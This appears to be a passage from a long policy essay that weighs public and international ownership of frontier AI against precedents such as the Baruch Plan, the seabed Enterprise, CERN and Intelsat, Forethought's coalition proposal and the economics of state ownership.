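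The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already owns potentially dangerous material, a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere. Governments and a private charity gave about $150 million for the reserve. This precedent is limited because nobody can make a bomb from the uranium without enriching it much further, and a thief cannot copy it as they could an AI system.

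### Immunity from courts

A 1946 convention makes the UN and its property immune from lawsuits unless the UN waives that immunity. It also bars governments from searching UN premises or confiscating UN assets. A UN-owned developer could therefore refuse a national court's order to hand over the system's weights, at least in theory.

The same immunity would leave people harmed by the system with few ways to seek compensation. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where the outbreak killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN was immune. The UN apologised in 2016 but did not accept legal liability. The convention requires the UN to offer another way of settling private disputes, but it decided the Haitian claims did not qualify.

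States could write a different rule into a treaty, as they did for the World Bank, whose articles allow lenders and other outsiders to sue it in some national courts, though its member states cannot. Such a rule would improve accountability, but it would also let judges in one country interfere with an organisation meant for all countries. A treaty could instead create an independent tribunal that can award damages, and require the developer to keep enough money or insurance to pay them.

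UN bodies also pay no direct taxes. Bostrom counts on taxes to spread some of a private AI company's profits, but if the UN owned the system, the public would get only what member states agreed to distribute.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments seriously discussed international ownership of a dangerous technology in 1946, the year after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan. The UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission to find ways to control atomic energy. In March, a group of American officials and scientists, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to run the world's uranium mines and every plant that could produce material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence.

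According to the report, inspection was not enough because, if countries could own enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with them. If only the Authority could own such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. MAGIC applies the same reasoning to AI. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a large training run was safe, because every large run outside the organisation would be illegal.

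Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a revised plan to the UN commission on 14 June. He kept the Authority's ownership or managerial control of dangerous activities and added swift punishment for violators. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment.

The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto because it expected the United States to have a majority in the UN and use it against the Soviets. Baruch's American critics thought the veto was hardly worth fighting over, since punishing a great power would mean war whether or not it had a veto.

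The two sides also disagreed about who should act first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to surveys and inspectors before then. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, with detailed controls to follow. Under his plan, the United States, which had fewer than ten bombs, would have given up its whole advantage before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

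On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Talks continued without success until 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of these works attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, as well as to the veto and the order of steps. Others emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. According to these works, the later Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because both superpowers could by then destroy each other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

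AI would make the problem of who goes first even harder, because a developer could give its model weights to a UN body and secretly keep a copy, which a country can't do with a bomb. Inspectors could monitor the large data centres needed to train the next model more easily than they could find every hidden copy. Controlling those data centres might also matter more, since newer models overtake old ones within months.

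A similar plan for aviation was also scaled back. Chesterman describes how internationalists in the 1930s and 1940s wanted a world air force under international command. In the UN Charter, members instead promised to make national forces available to the Security Council under agreements to be negotiated "as soon as possible", but no state has ever concluded one.

### The seabed Enterprise

The Enterprise got further than the Baruch Plan, because states wrote it into a treaty that is now in force. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, to be the common heritage of mankind. It created the International Seabed Authority to manage them. The Enterprise was to be the Authority's own mining company.

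To give the Enterprise good sites, the convention required a company that wanted to mine to find an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would choose one half and reserve it for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company would get the other. Since the company did not know which half it would keep, it had no reason to offer a poor one.

Member states also had to finance the Enterprise's first mine. They would lend half the money interest-free, in the same proportions as their UN dues, and guarantee commercial loans for the rest. Private miners had to make their technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy suitable equipment elsewhere.

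The United States, Britain and West Germany did not sign the convention. They objected to paying for a public competitor and making their companies supply it with technology. In 1994 states adopted a second agreement to bring the industrial countries in. It cancelled the duty to finance a mine and the compulsory transfer of technology. The Enterprise would have to begin with joint ventures, and the Authority's staff would carry out the Enterprise's functions until it was ready to operate independently. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States still has not ratified the convention.

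At the end of 2025 the Enterprise had an interim director-general but no mining operation, and the Authority had not finished its rules for commercial mining. Private companies have meanwhile used the reserved sites. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, explores some of them through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, as the rules allow. In April 2025 it applied to mine the international seabed under American law, without waiting for the Authority.

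A UN-owned AI developer would need money from rich countries and technology from their companies, the same two things the Enterprise lost in 1994. The comparison is imperfect because seabed mining was a distant commercial prospect, and governments might make larger sacrifices if they thought AI threatened their survival. But a treaty that gives a public body the right to operate does little if its members can refuse to fund it.

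### The UN's budget and a frontier developer's costs

The UN's regular budget for 2026, which funds its political, legal, human rights and development work, is about $3.45 billion. Anthropic spent that much on computing roughly every ten weeks in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter alone was about three times the UN's annual figure.

The regular budget covers only part of UN spending. Peacekeeping had a separate budget of about $5.4 billion for the year to June 2026, and the whole UN system, including agencies such as the World Food Programme, spent roughly $70 billion in 2023. Governments can therefore give the UN large sums when they want to, but most of that money is for particular purposes, such as food aid, and the UN could not move it to AI.

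Suppose states raised $141 billion, as much as Anthropic had raised before its share offering, in the same proportions as UN dues. The United States would owe 22 per cent, or $31 billion, and China about $28 billion. The poorest members would each owe 0.001 per cent, or $1.4 million. If votes were equal, as in the General Assembly, each of these members would have the same vote as the United States. The largest contributors would probably insist on voting rules closer to the World Bank's, and the poorest countries would then lose much of the influence that UN ownership was supposed to give them.

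The UN also has trouble collecting what members already owe. It ended 2025 with about $1.6 billion in unpaid dues to the regular budget, nearly half a year's spending, and the United States was the largest debtor. A developer with long-term computing contracts could not survive many late payments on that scale. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including 31 UN bodies.

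### What the UN does about AI in 2026

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two AI bodies, a scientific panel and an annual conference of governments. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They assess existing research and write a yearly report that must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so they cannot tell governments what to do.

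The United States opposed even this. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July, covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio, now one of the panel's two chairs, said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

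The conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The diplomats who chaired it reported that views still differed on the "institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The second meeting will be in New York in May 2027.

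Neither body can currently own an AI system, because both are part of the UN and have no legal personality of their own. Any computer or model would belong to the UN, which can hold property, but the UN resolution gives the two bodies no mandate to build or run anything. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General must support them from existing resources and voluntary donations. Hausenloy and Dennis estimated in 2023 that a panel of this kind could operate on about $6 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spends on three hours of computing. The resolution also excludes military AI, which would be awkward for the owner if armies wanted to use the system.

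The General Assembly could give the UN a larger role later. It will review its digital policies in September 2027 and may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue. For now, the UN's plans for spreading the benefits of AI depend heavily on private companies. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that developing countries need these companies' investment to build data centres and gain expertise, and may become more dependent on them as a result. Public ownership of computing could reduce that dependence, but it would still require funding for chips.

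China supports a central role for the UN in overseeing AI, at least in public. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by mostly Chinese experts, calls for UN-centred governance but does not propose UN ownership. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes as an alternative institutional structure. If the two leading AI powers back different institutions, neither could credibly promise to own AI for everyone.

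### Deadlock, slowness and undemocratic members

Opponents often expect a UN project to end in deadlock. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* prefers a coalition of countries partly because it would be less vulnerable to a stalemate in the Security Council. Supporters can answer that a treaty body does not need the Council's approval and that its members could decide by majority vote. The members could also leave technical choices to professional managers, as governments do at the World Bank.

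Deadlock might make a dangerous system safer if the rules said that nobody could train a more powerful model until enough members agreed. But a divided board might also fail to repair or shut down a model already in use, unless the managers could do so without a vote. The United States or China could also stay out whatever the voting rules were, and that would matter more than a veto inside the organisation.

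The objection that the UN is slow has better support. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, takes about two years on average to adopt a new standard, according to Hausenloy and Dennis, and research projects coordinated by the IAEA take one to two years at best to produce results. An AI developer that moved at that speed would fall several generations behind. But these examples concern agreements between governments, and UN agencies can act faster when they run services themselves. UNICEF buys vaccines for nearly half the world's children without asking the General Assembly to approve each order.

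Supporters of a monopoly answer instead that MAGIC would be slow on purpose, since with no rivals it could spend years testing one model. This is a good reply if the ban on other development works. Otherwise, the careful organisation falls behind and the least careful developers take the lead. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on enforcing the ban before the UN body slows down.

One objection to UN ownership is that many members are dictatorships, and their governments would vote on a system that could help them watch and control their own people. Bengio argued in 2023 that authoritarian rulers are also more likely to make unsafe decisions about AI, because they face fewer checks and care more about keeping power. So he wanted a group of democracies to host and mostly fund the independent laboratories, which would share some of their safety methods with every country.

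The best argument for including dictatorships is that leaving them out would not stop them from building AI. Forethought accepts that a UN-led project would be more legitimate than a coalition and more likely to include China, which could reduce the risk of a race or a war. AI also affects people who live under dictatorships, and excluding their governments gives them no voice either.

Giving each country one vote represents people poorly. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A treaty could weight votes by population, ban uses such as mass surveillance, and require a very large majority to change the ban. But the governments most likely to break the ban would also help to negotiate it, and China would have little reason to join an organisation that restricted what it does at home.

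## The case for a project owned by a group of states

A few governments that already have the money, chips and researchers could sign a treaty and own an AI system together, without waiting for all 193 UN members to agree. Other countries could join later. The owners would share the system's costs and profits and vote on how to use it.

People who propose a project owned by a group of states usually have either CERN or Intelsat in mind. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, gives every member state an equal vote. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite network, gave more votes to the members that used the network more.

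### CERN

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953. Each member pays according to its national income and has one vote on the governing council, so Germany pays far more than Slovakia for the same vote. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. In 1993 CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented there. CERN has no commercial product to sell for profit. Its members control it but take no earnings from it, so on Hansmann's definition they are not its owners.

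Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains why the comparison with CERN appeals to people. Particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, much as frontier AI has. CERN also grew one machine at a time, so governments never had to commit everything at once.

But CERN costs its members only about 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing each month in the first half of 2026. Its rules would also suit AI badly. CERN must publish its results, which for an AI project could mean publishing the weights of a dangerous model. And if the United States joined eight of its allies on CERN's terms, it would pay around 60 per cent of the budget but have only one of the nine votes.

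### Intelsat

The US government committed to a global satellite network in 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in space. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States chose not to build the network alone, though it could have. The government wanted to win over developing countries, and a shared network would do that better than an American one. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

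American officials kept the negotiations out of the UN because they expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand equal votes. They negotiated instead with a bloc of European states, Canada, Japan and Australia. These countries signed an interim treaty in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the law behind the project. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969.

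The treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), made the members joint owners of the satellites in proportion to their contributions. The negotiators based votes on estimated use of the network, which gave the United States about 60 per cent at first, and new members could never push its share below half. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the network and hired other companies to develop the technology.

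The Americans got these terms by promising to renegotiate them later. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), took effect in 1973. It made Intelsat the owner of the satellites and tied each member's investment to its use of them. It also capped the American vote at 40 per cent and ended COMSAT's role as manager by 1979.

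Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. It had to cut its prices to compete in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination forced it to make the same cuts in poor ones. The Cold War had also ended, so the United States cared less about using satellites to win friends. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after 37 years of joint ownership by states, when the largest members no longer needed it.

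### A vote under Intelsat's rules

Under the 1964 treaty, members had to try to agree unanimously. If they failed, they decided ordinary questions by a majority of the votes cast. For fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the supporters' combined votes had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5. For some of these decisions, the margin fell to 8.5 if the members had not decided within 60 days.

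Suppose member A has 58 votes, B has 14, C has 11, D has 9 and E has 8. An important decision then needs 58 + 12.5 = 70.5 votes, or 66.5 after the delay.

| Members in favour | Votes | Ordinary decision | Important decision | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 58 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A and B | 72 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A and C | 69 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A and E | 66 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
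| B, C, D and E | 42 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A can pass any ordinary decision alone and can block any decision. To approve a budget, it needs either B or two of the smaller members. After a 60-day wait, support from C or D alone is enough. B, C and D can still stop A if they vote together, because E doesn't have enough votes to help A.

In the real case, Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so after 60 days the United States could go ahead with their support even if every European member objected. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps because everyone could predict the result of a vote. Once its share had fallen to 40 per cent, the United States could no longer win even a simple majority alone.

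### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has proposed an international AGI project that follows this model. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's best chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group so that China might join later.

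The United States would get 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries outside the project that follow its rules. The project would sell the last 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Only countries could vote, so companies would hold non-voting shares like Anthropic's Class N stock.

With 52 per cent, the United States could make most decisions alone. As Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains, the aim is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and leave daily management to the Americans. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its values, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States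 would have to persuade five other founders, and any four of those founders could block a decision.

However, the draft treaty attached to the proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes and drops the count of founders. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and the outside countries' shares carried no votes either, the United States would have 52 of the 67 voting shares, or 78 per cent, enough to make every major decision alone. The count of founders gives the allies a real veto, so they would be unwise to sign a treaty without it.

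Forethought also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tried to take over the project once it had AGI. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to a switch that shut them all down. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine founders agreed. Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse this. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

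#### What the companies would do

The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. It would own the resulting models, and its members would decide whether a company could sell them.

Member countries would stop anyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved. That is a thousand times the limit in the MAGIC plan. To get approval, a company would have to accept checks to confirm that its model could not do much AI research by itself. Companies could still build some large models, but not ones that might rapidly improve AI.

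Under this plan, governments would not have to buy Anthropic for $1.7 trillion, a large advantage over nationalisation. Shareholders would keep their company, but it would become a contractor for work on frontier models. Many would probably fight that because they bought the stock hoping to own the most valuable models.

The project would still be very expensive. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Outside countries would get their 10 per cent free, so the other shareholders would cover the whole cost. The United States would pay about $580 billion for such a run, nearly two-thirds of what it spent on defence last year. Forethought gives cost-sharing as one reason for the United States to join, but the other eight founders would pay only about $170 billion between them, about a sixth of the total. Selling shares to companies and other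 countries would raise more.

#### What other countries would get

A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it didn't train frontier models without permission and didn't attack members. It could then buy access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

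Countries in good standing would also share the 10 per cent of the stock, with half divided equally between countries and half according to population. If the project were worth as much as Anthropic is now, and all 184 UN members outside the founding group qualified, Tuvalu's stake would be worth about $460 million, or $46,000 a person, and India's about $17 billion, or $12 a person. A government that wanted to help poor people, and not just small countries, would divide the whole 10 per cent by population.

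The yearly income from those shares would be smaller still, so the project would have to become far more valuable than any company today before that income made much difference to anyone in India. Forethought expects AGI to be that valuable. If Forethought is wrong, low-priced access to the models would probably be worth more to these countries than the shares.

#### Why Forethought prefers a coalition

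Forethought thinks a project run by the United States alone would be quicker and easier to keep secret than the coalition it proposes, but would make it easier for one government or leader to use AI to establish a dictatorship. In a coalition of democracies, each member would want protection from the others, and their leaders are unlikely to all want to rule as autocrats. Allies would also bring chips and researchers, so the coalition might have a longer lead over competitors.

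Regulated private companies would probably innovate more and concentrate power less, but they would keep racing each other. A single project could slow down at a dangerous moment, and Forethought says even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. Forethought also expects governments to protect the model's weights better than companies do.

Forethought thinks a UN-led project would have more legitimacy than a coalition of states, but would be harder to set up and would have to concede more to authoritarian governments. It calls its own proposed list of member states unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, and defends the list only on the grounds that the United States might accept it.

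The plan is tentative. Forethought does not intend to develop it further, and its author is now less sure that an international project is desirable at all, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe. The preference for a coalition over private companies is therefore weaker than the plan's detail suggests.

### An American-led partnership

Belfield proposes a looser arrangement, a public-private partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The model is the F-35 fighter jet, which Lockheed Martin builds with partners in several allied countries. Those countries share the cost, and the ones that pay more get more of the technology and receive their jets sooner. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

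The partnership would begin with one pilot project and grow if that went well. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership. Companies would get them once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. Governments could arrange this through their control of chip exports, without banning private frontier models.

The allies would have much less power than under Forethought's plan. Belfield expects the US government to consult the allies but make the decisions itself. The computers would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. An ally that objected could complain or leave, but it would have no vote. By Hansmann's definition, the allies would be closer to customers who had paid in advance than to owners.

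Belfield thinks the allies would still have some bargaining power, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs and TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips. In principle, the allies could withhold these and build a rival system. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for defence, so Belfield doubts the threat would be credible. The same doubt applies to Forethought's plan, which depends on a group of allies agreeing on terms before they approach Washington.

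Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one, and ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement. The first place for preventing misuse is hard to accept because one government would make all the decisions, and allies who could see what was happening might expose an abuse but could not vote to stop it.

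### Where the comparisons break down

CERN's particle research has no immediate military or commercial use, so its members can publish everything without losing much. Belfield rejects CERN as a model for frontier AI because it is valuable to armies and companies, even though both fields face rising costs.

Intelsat is a closer match because it sold a service and mattered to governments. But telephone companies could already estimate demand for international calls, and Intelsat's members used those estimates to divide the votes. Nobody can say how much each country will use an AI system that doesn't exist yet, which is presumably why Forethought bases votes on negotiated shares. Armies also built their own satellites for secret work, so Intelsat's members never had to share their most sensitive technology. An AI project could not separate commercial and military work so easily, because the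 same model might write software for a bank and plan a cyberattack.

The United States wanted a quick win in the space race and was already ahead in satellite communications. The Soviet Union did not set up Intersputnik, its rival to Intelsat, until 1971, and the network stayed small. Intelsat's members could therefore spend years negotiating a permanent treaty without worrying that someone would overtake them. An AI coalition would have to worry about this, because Chinese developers are only months behind.

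The promise to renegotiate might also be worth less this time. European governments accepted American control in 1964 because they expected their own technology to improve and strengthen their position later. Forethought's draft treaty includes a similar promise, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But if AGI gave the United States a growing lead, the allies would be in a weaker position by the time they renegotiated. They should therefore put the protections they need in the first treaty.

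### Would leaving China out start a race?

Both plans would try to keep a coalition ahead of China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that trying to win could create the race that Americans fear. They find little public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, and argue that most talk of a race comes from the United States. If China came to believe it was in a race, each side would have a reason to cut safety work, and either might attack the other's data centres before falling too far behind.

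Their evidence about China is public, so it cannot rule out a secret programme. But the small investment by China's national AI fund in DeepSeek fits their view. Beijing would find it hard to ignore a treaty among nine countries to build AGI first and restrict everyone else.

Forethought replies that China would have reasons to cooperate. It could buy shares and votes as an ordinary member, or stay outside and still receive benefits. Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since China joined in 1977, the year after Taiwan's withdrawal took effect. But China had no competing network to give up then. Under Forethought's plan it would have to stop training its own frontier models, and if it stayed outside, its free stake would be just under 1 per cent, while the United States would have 52 per cent. A country with its own leading developers seems unlikely to accept that unless it is already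 convinced that it would lose the AI race.

Belfield would exclude China from the project because of the risk of theft, but argues that a coalition would frighten China less than a purely American project would. An American president would find it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret with a dozen allied governments involved. The partners could also let China verify what they were training, much as the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear weapons. This is a good argument for including allies if an American project is going to happen anyway, but it doesn't show that a coalition is safer than no project.

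A long lead would answer the objection better, and the allies might gain one by denying China chips. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly relaxed its chip export controls, including for Nvidia's powerful H200. If the coalition's lead were only a few months, a single pause of the length Forethought has in mind would use it all up.

Rendall and colleagues would prefer the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and want the United States to share what it learns even if China does not. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been a disaster for Americans too. Governments could share safety research in the same way whoever owned the AI.

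*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes making the two rivals, the United States and China, the first members of an executive council, so neither would have to fear a coalition that excluded it. A technical body would set limits on AI development and check that countries kept to them. But the agreement is designed to restrain AI, so it would not give the public a share in owning AI.

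## Whether a state can run a powerful AI system well

A national laboratory, a UN agency or a coalition of states would need public officials to run a frontier developer, or to hire and supervise someone who could. Critics expect officials to do this badly. Economists have studied how well public officials handle prisons, airlines, refuse collection and many other services, and their answer depends on the task.

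### A model of public and private owners

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private company to do it. Their main example is a prison. If a contract could describe every detail of a well-run prison, it would not matter who owned the prison. But nobody can foresee every situation, so the owner decides whatever the contract leaves out.

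The prison's manager can work on two things that the contract does not cover. One is cutting costs, for example by hiring less experienced guards, which also lowers quality. The other is improving quality. Effort e on cost-cutting saves c(e) but does b(e) of damage to quality, and effort i on improvements adds β(i), after paying for them. Society does best when the manager chooses the efforts that maximise

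c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

A private owner can cut costs without asking and keeps the whole saving, while the public suffers the damage. To earn anything from an improvement, the owner has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The owner therefore maximises

c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

The owner cuts costs too much because its payoff leaves out the resulting damage, b(e). It also improves quality too little because it receives only half of the benefit, β(i).

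A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change, and so has to take the damage into account. But the government could also replace the manager and still use part of the idea. If λ is the fraction of the gain that depends on this particular manager, who gets half of that fraction, the manager maximises

(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

This manager puts too little effort into both.

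Suppose an AI developer could save $10 million by shrinking its safety-testing team. The cut would do $9.5 million of damage and take $1 million worth of the manager's effort, so society would lose $0.5 million. The developer could also invent a better safety test, which would be worth $10 million after costs and take $3 million worth of effort.

| | Smaller testing team | Better safety test |
|---|---|---|
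| Society | Loses $0.5m | Gains $7m |
| Private owner | Gains $9m, so does it | Gains $2m, so does it |
| Public manager, λ = ½ | Loses $0.9m, so doesn't | Loses $0.5m, so doesn't |
| Public manager, λ = 1 | Loses $0.75m, so doesn't | Gains $2m, so does it |

The public manager in the last row is irreplaceable and makes the right choice both times. A frontier developer's best researchers are nearly irreplaceable, which is a surprisingly good argument for a public laboratory. But the government would have to pay them half of what their ideas were worth. Schneier and Sanders want their national laboratories to pay civil service salaries, which would rule that out.

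In the model, a private owner always has lower costs, but quality can be higher or lower. American private prisons were perhaps 10 per cent cheaper than public ones in the 1990s. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. This comparison covers only three prisons, and the private one may have recorded injuries more carefully.

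The case for public ownership is weaker when customers can judge quality and switch supplier, because a private owner who cuts costs too far then loses business. Regulation also weakens it. Hart and colleagues treat regulation as a kind of contract, so the better a government can write and enforce safety rules, the less it needs to own the developer.

### Which AI tasks suit a public owner

Hart and colleagues would leave refuse collection and weapons design to companies, because careless refuse collection does little harm and an army can test a weapon against a specification. They would keep foreign policy, the police and the armed forces public. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him at once, but it might have to wait for a private army to break its contract before acting, and that could be too late.

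They wrote about AI nowhere in the paper, but the same conditions sort AI tasks fairly well:

| Task | What matters in the model | Better owner |
|---|---|---|
| Running data centres | A contract can specify speed, security and reliability | Private |
| Everyday assistants | Users can judge much of the quality and switch | Private |
| Translating sensitive official documents | Errors and leaks are costly, and the office cannot easily check a supplier | Public |
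| Testing for catastrophic risks | Cutting corners could do enormous damage | Public |
| Guarding a model as dangerous as a weapon | The state may need to act on suspicion alone | Public |
| Training frontier models | Innovation matters, but nobody can fully specify safety | Unclear |

It is hard to decide whether a company or a state should train a powerful AI system, because training resembles both designing weapons and running a prison. A buyer can measure how well a model writes software, which favours a company. It is much harder to specify in a contract how thoroughly a developer must look for dangers no one has thought of yet. A government could leave training to companies and do the risk testing itself, provided it had the power to stop a release.

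### How state companies have performed

Megginson and Netter (2001), in *From State to Market*, reviewed research on privatisation in rich, developing and formerly communist countries and concluded that private firms are more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Some state firms were also expensive to keep. In 1982, Mexico's state firms produced 14 per cent of national income and received transfers and subsidies worth 12.7 per cent of national income.

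Mühlenkamp (2013), in *From State to Market Revisited*, disputes that conclusion and finds the evidence much more mixed. His review covers 19 earlier surveys, which include about 250 separate studies, and two statistical analyses that pool results. In one survey of 52 publications, only three found that public firms performed better and six found no clear difference. In another, of 17 papers mostly on refuse collection and electricity, eight favoured public firms and four favoured private ones. Three early surveys drew largely on the same studies, yet two firmly favoured private firms and the third found no systematic evidence that public firms were less cost-effective.

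Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A public water company that charges only enough to cover its costs makes little profit but can still be efficient. Mühlenkamp therefore prefers to compare costs and productivity. He also points out that governments often use state firms to create jobs or serve poor areas, and that accounts rarely show the value of this.

Comparisons may also partly reflect which firms were healthy to begin with, because governments take over failing firms to rescue them and tend to sell the ones that investors want. Mühlenkamp concentrates on Western countries, where he expects effective markets and regulators to make private firms more efficient than elsewhere, so his results may not apply to poorer countries. A World Bank review, *Public versus Private Ownership*, found the theory more ambiguous than the evidence, which in most cases favoured private firms.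 The average state company probably performs worse than a private one, but the gap varies greatly between industries.

Competition explains some of that variation. The survey of 52 publications found that cost differences became insignificant when public and private producers competed on equal terms. The state holding company Temasek, for example, owns more than half of Singapore Airlines, but the airline has no domestic routes and has had to compete with foreign airlines for passengers since 1972. It became one of the world's most admired airlines, although the state did help it in a crisis in 2020, when Temasek backed a fundraising of up to S$15 billion. A public AI developer might benefit from similar pressure if it had to compete with Anthropic and Google, but one with a legal monopoly, such as MAGIC, would not face that pressure.

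### Apertus, a publicly built model

Switzerland has one of the most complete examples of publicly built AI. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights). According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a core team of 17 trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 specialised chips at a time.

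A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed to train a model at six for each parameter and token. For the larger Apertus model that gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴

This is about six times the limit at which MAGIC would have banned outside training, but about a 160th of the limit in Forethought's plan.

Apertus was cheap by the standards of frontier companies. *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), puts the cost of electricity for training at more than a million Swiss francs. LabIndex's *Swiss AI* reports that the universities' governing board contributed 20 million francs to the wider programme. The main expense was computing, done on a public supercomputer called Alps. More than 800 researchers share over 20 million chip-hours a year on it, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. If those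 chips rented for $2.50 an hour, a year's use would cost about $50 million, about as much as Anthropic spent on computing each day in the first half of 2026.

Apertus's developers published the model's weights, training code, data preparation recipes and intermediate versions, so outsiders can check how they made it. They left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training by January 2025, even where older copies of the pages were available. These choices made Apertus easier to trust but reduced its training data.

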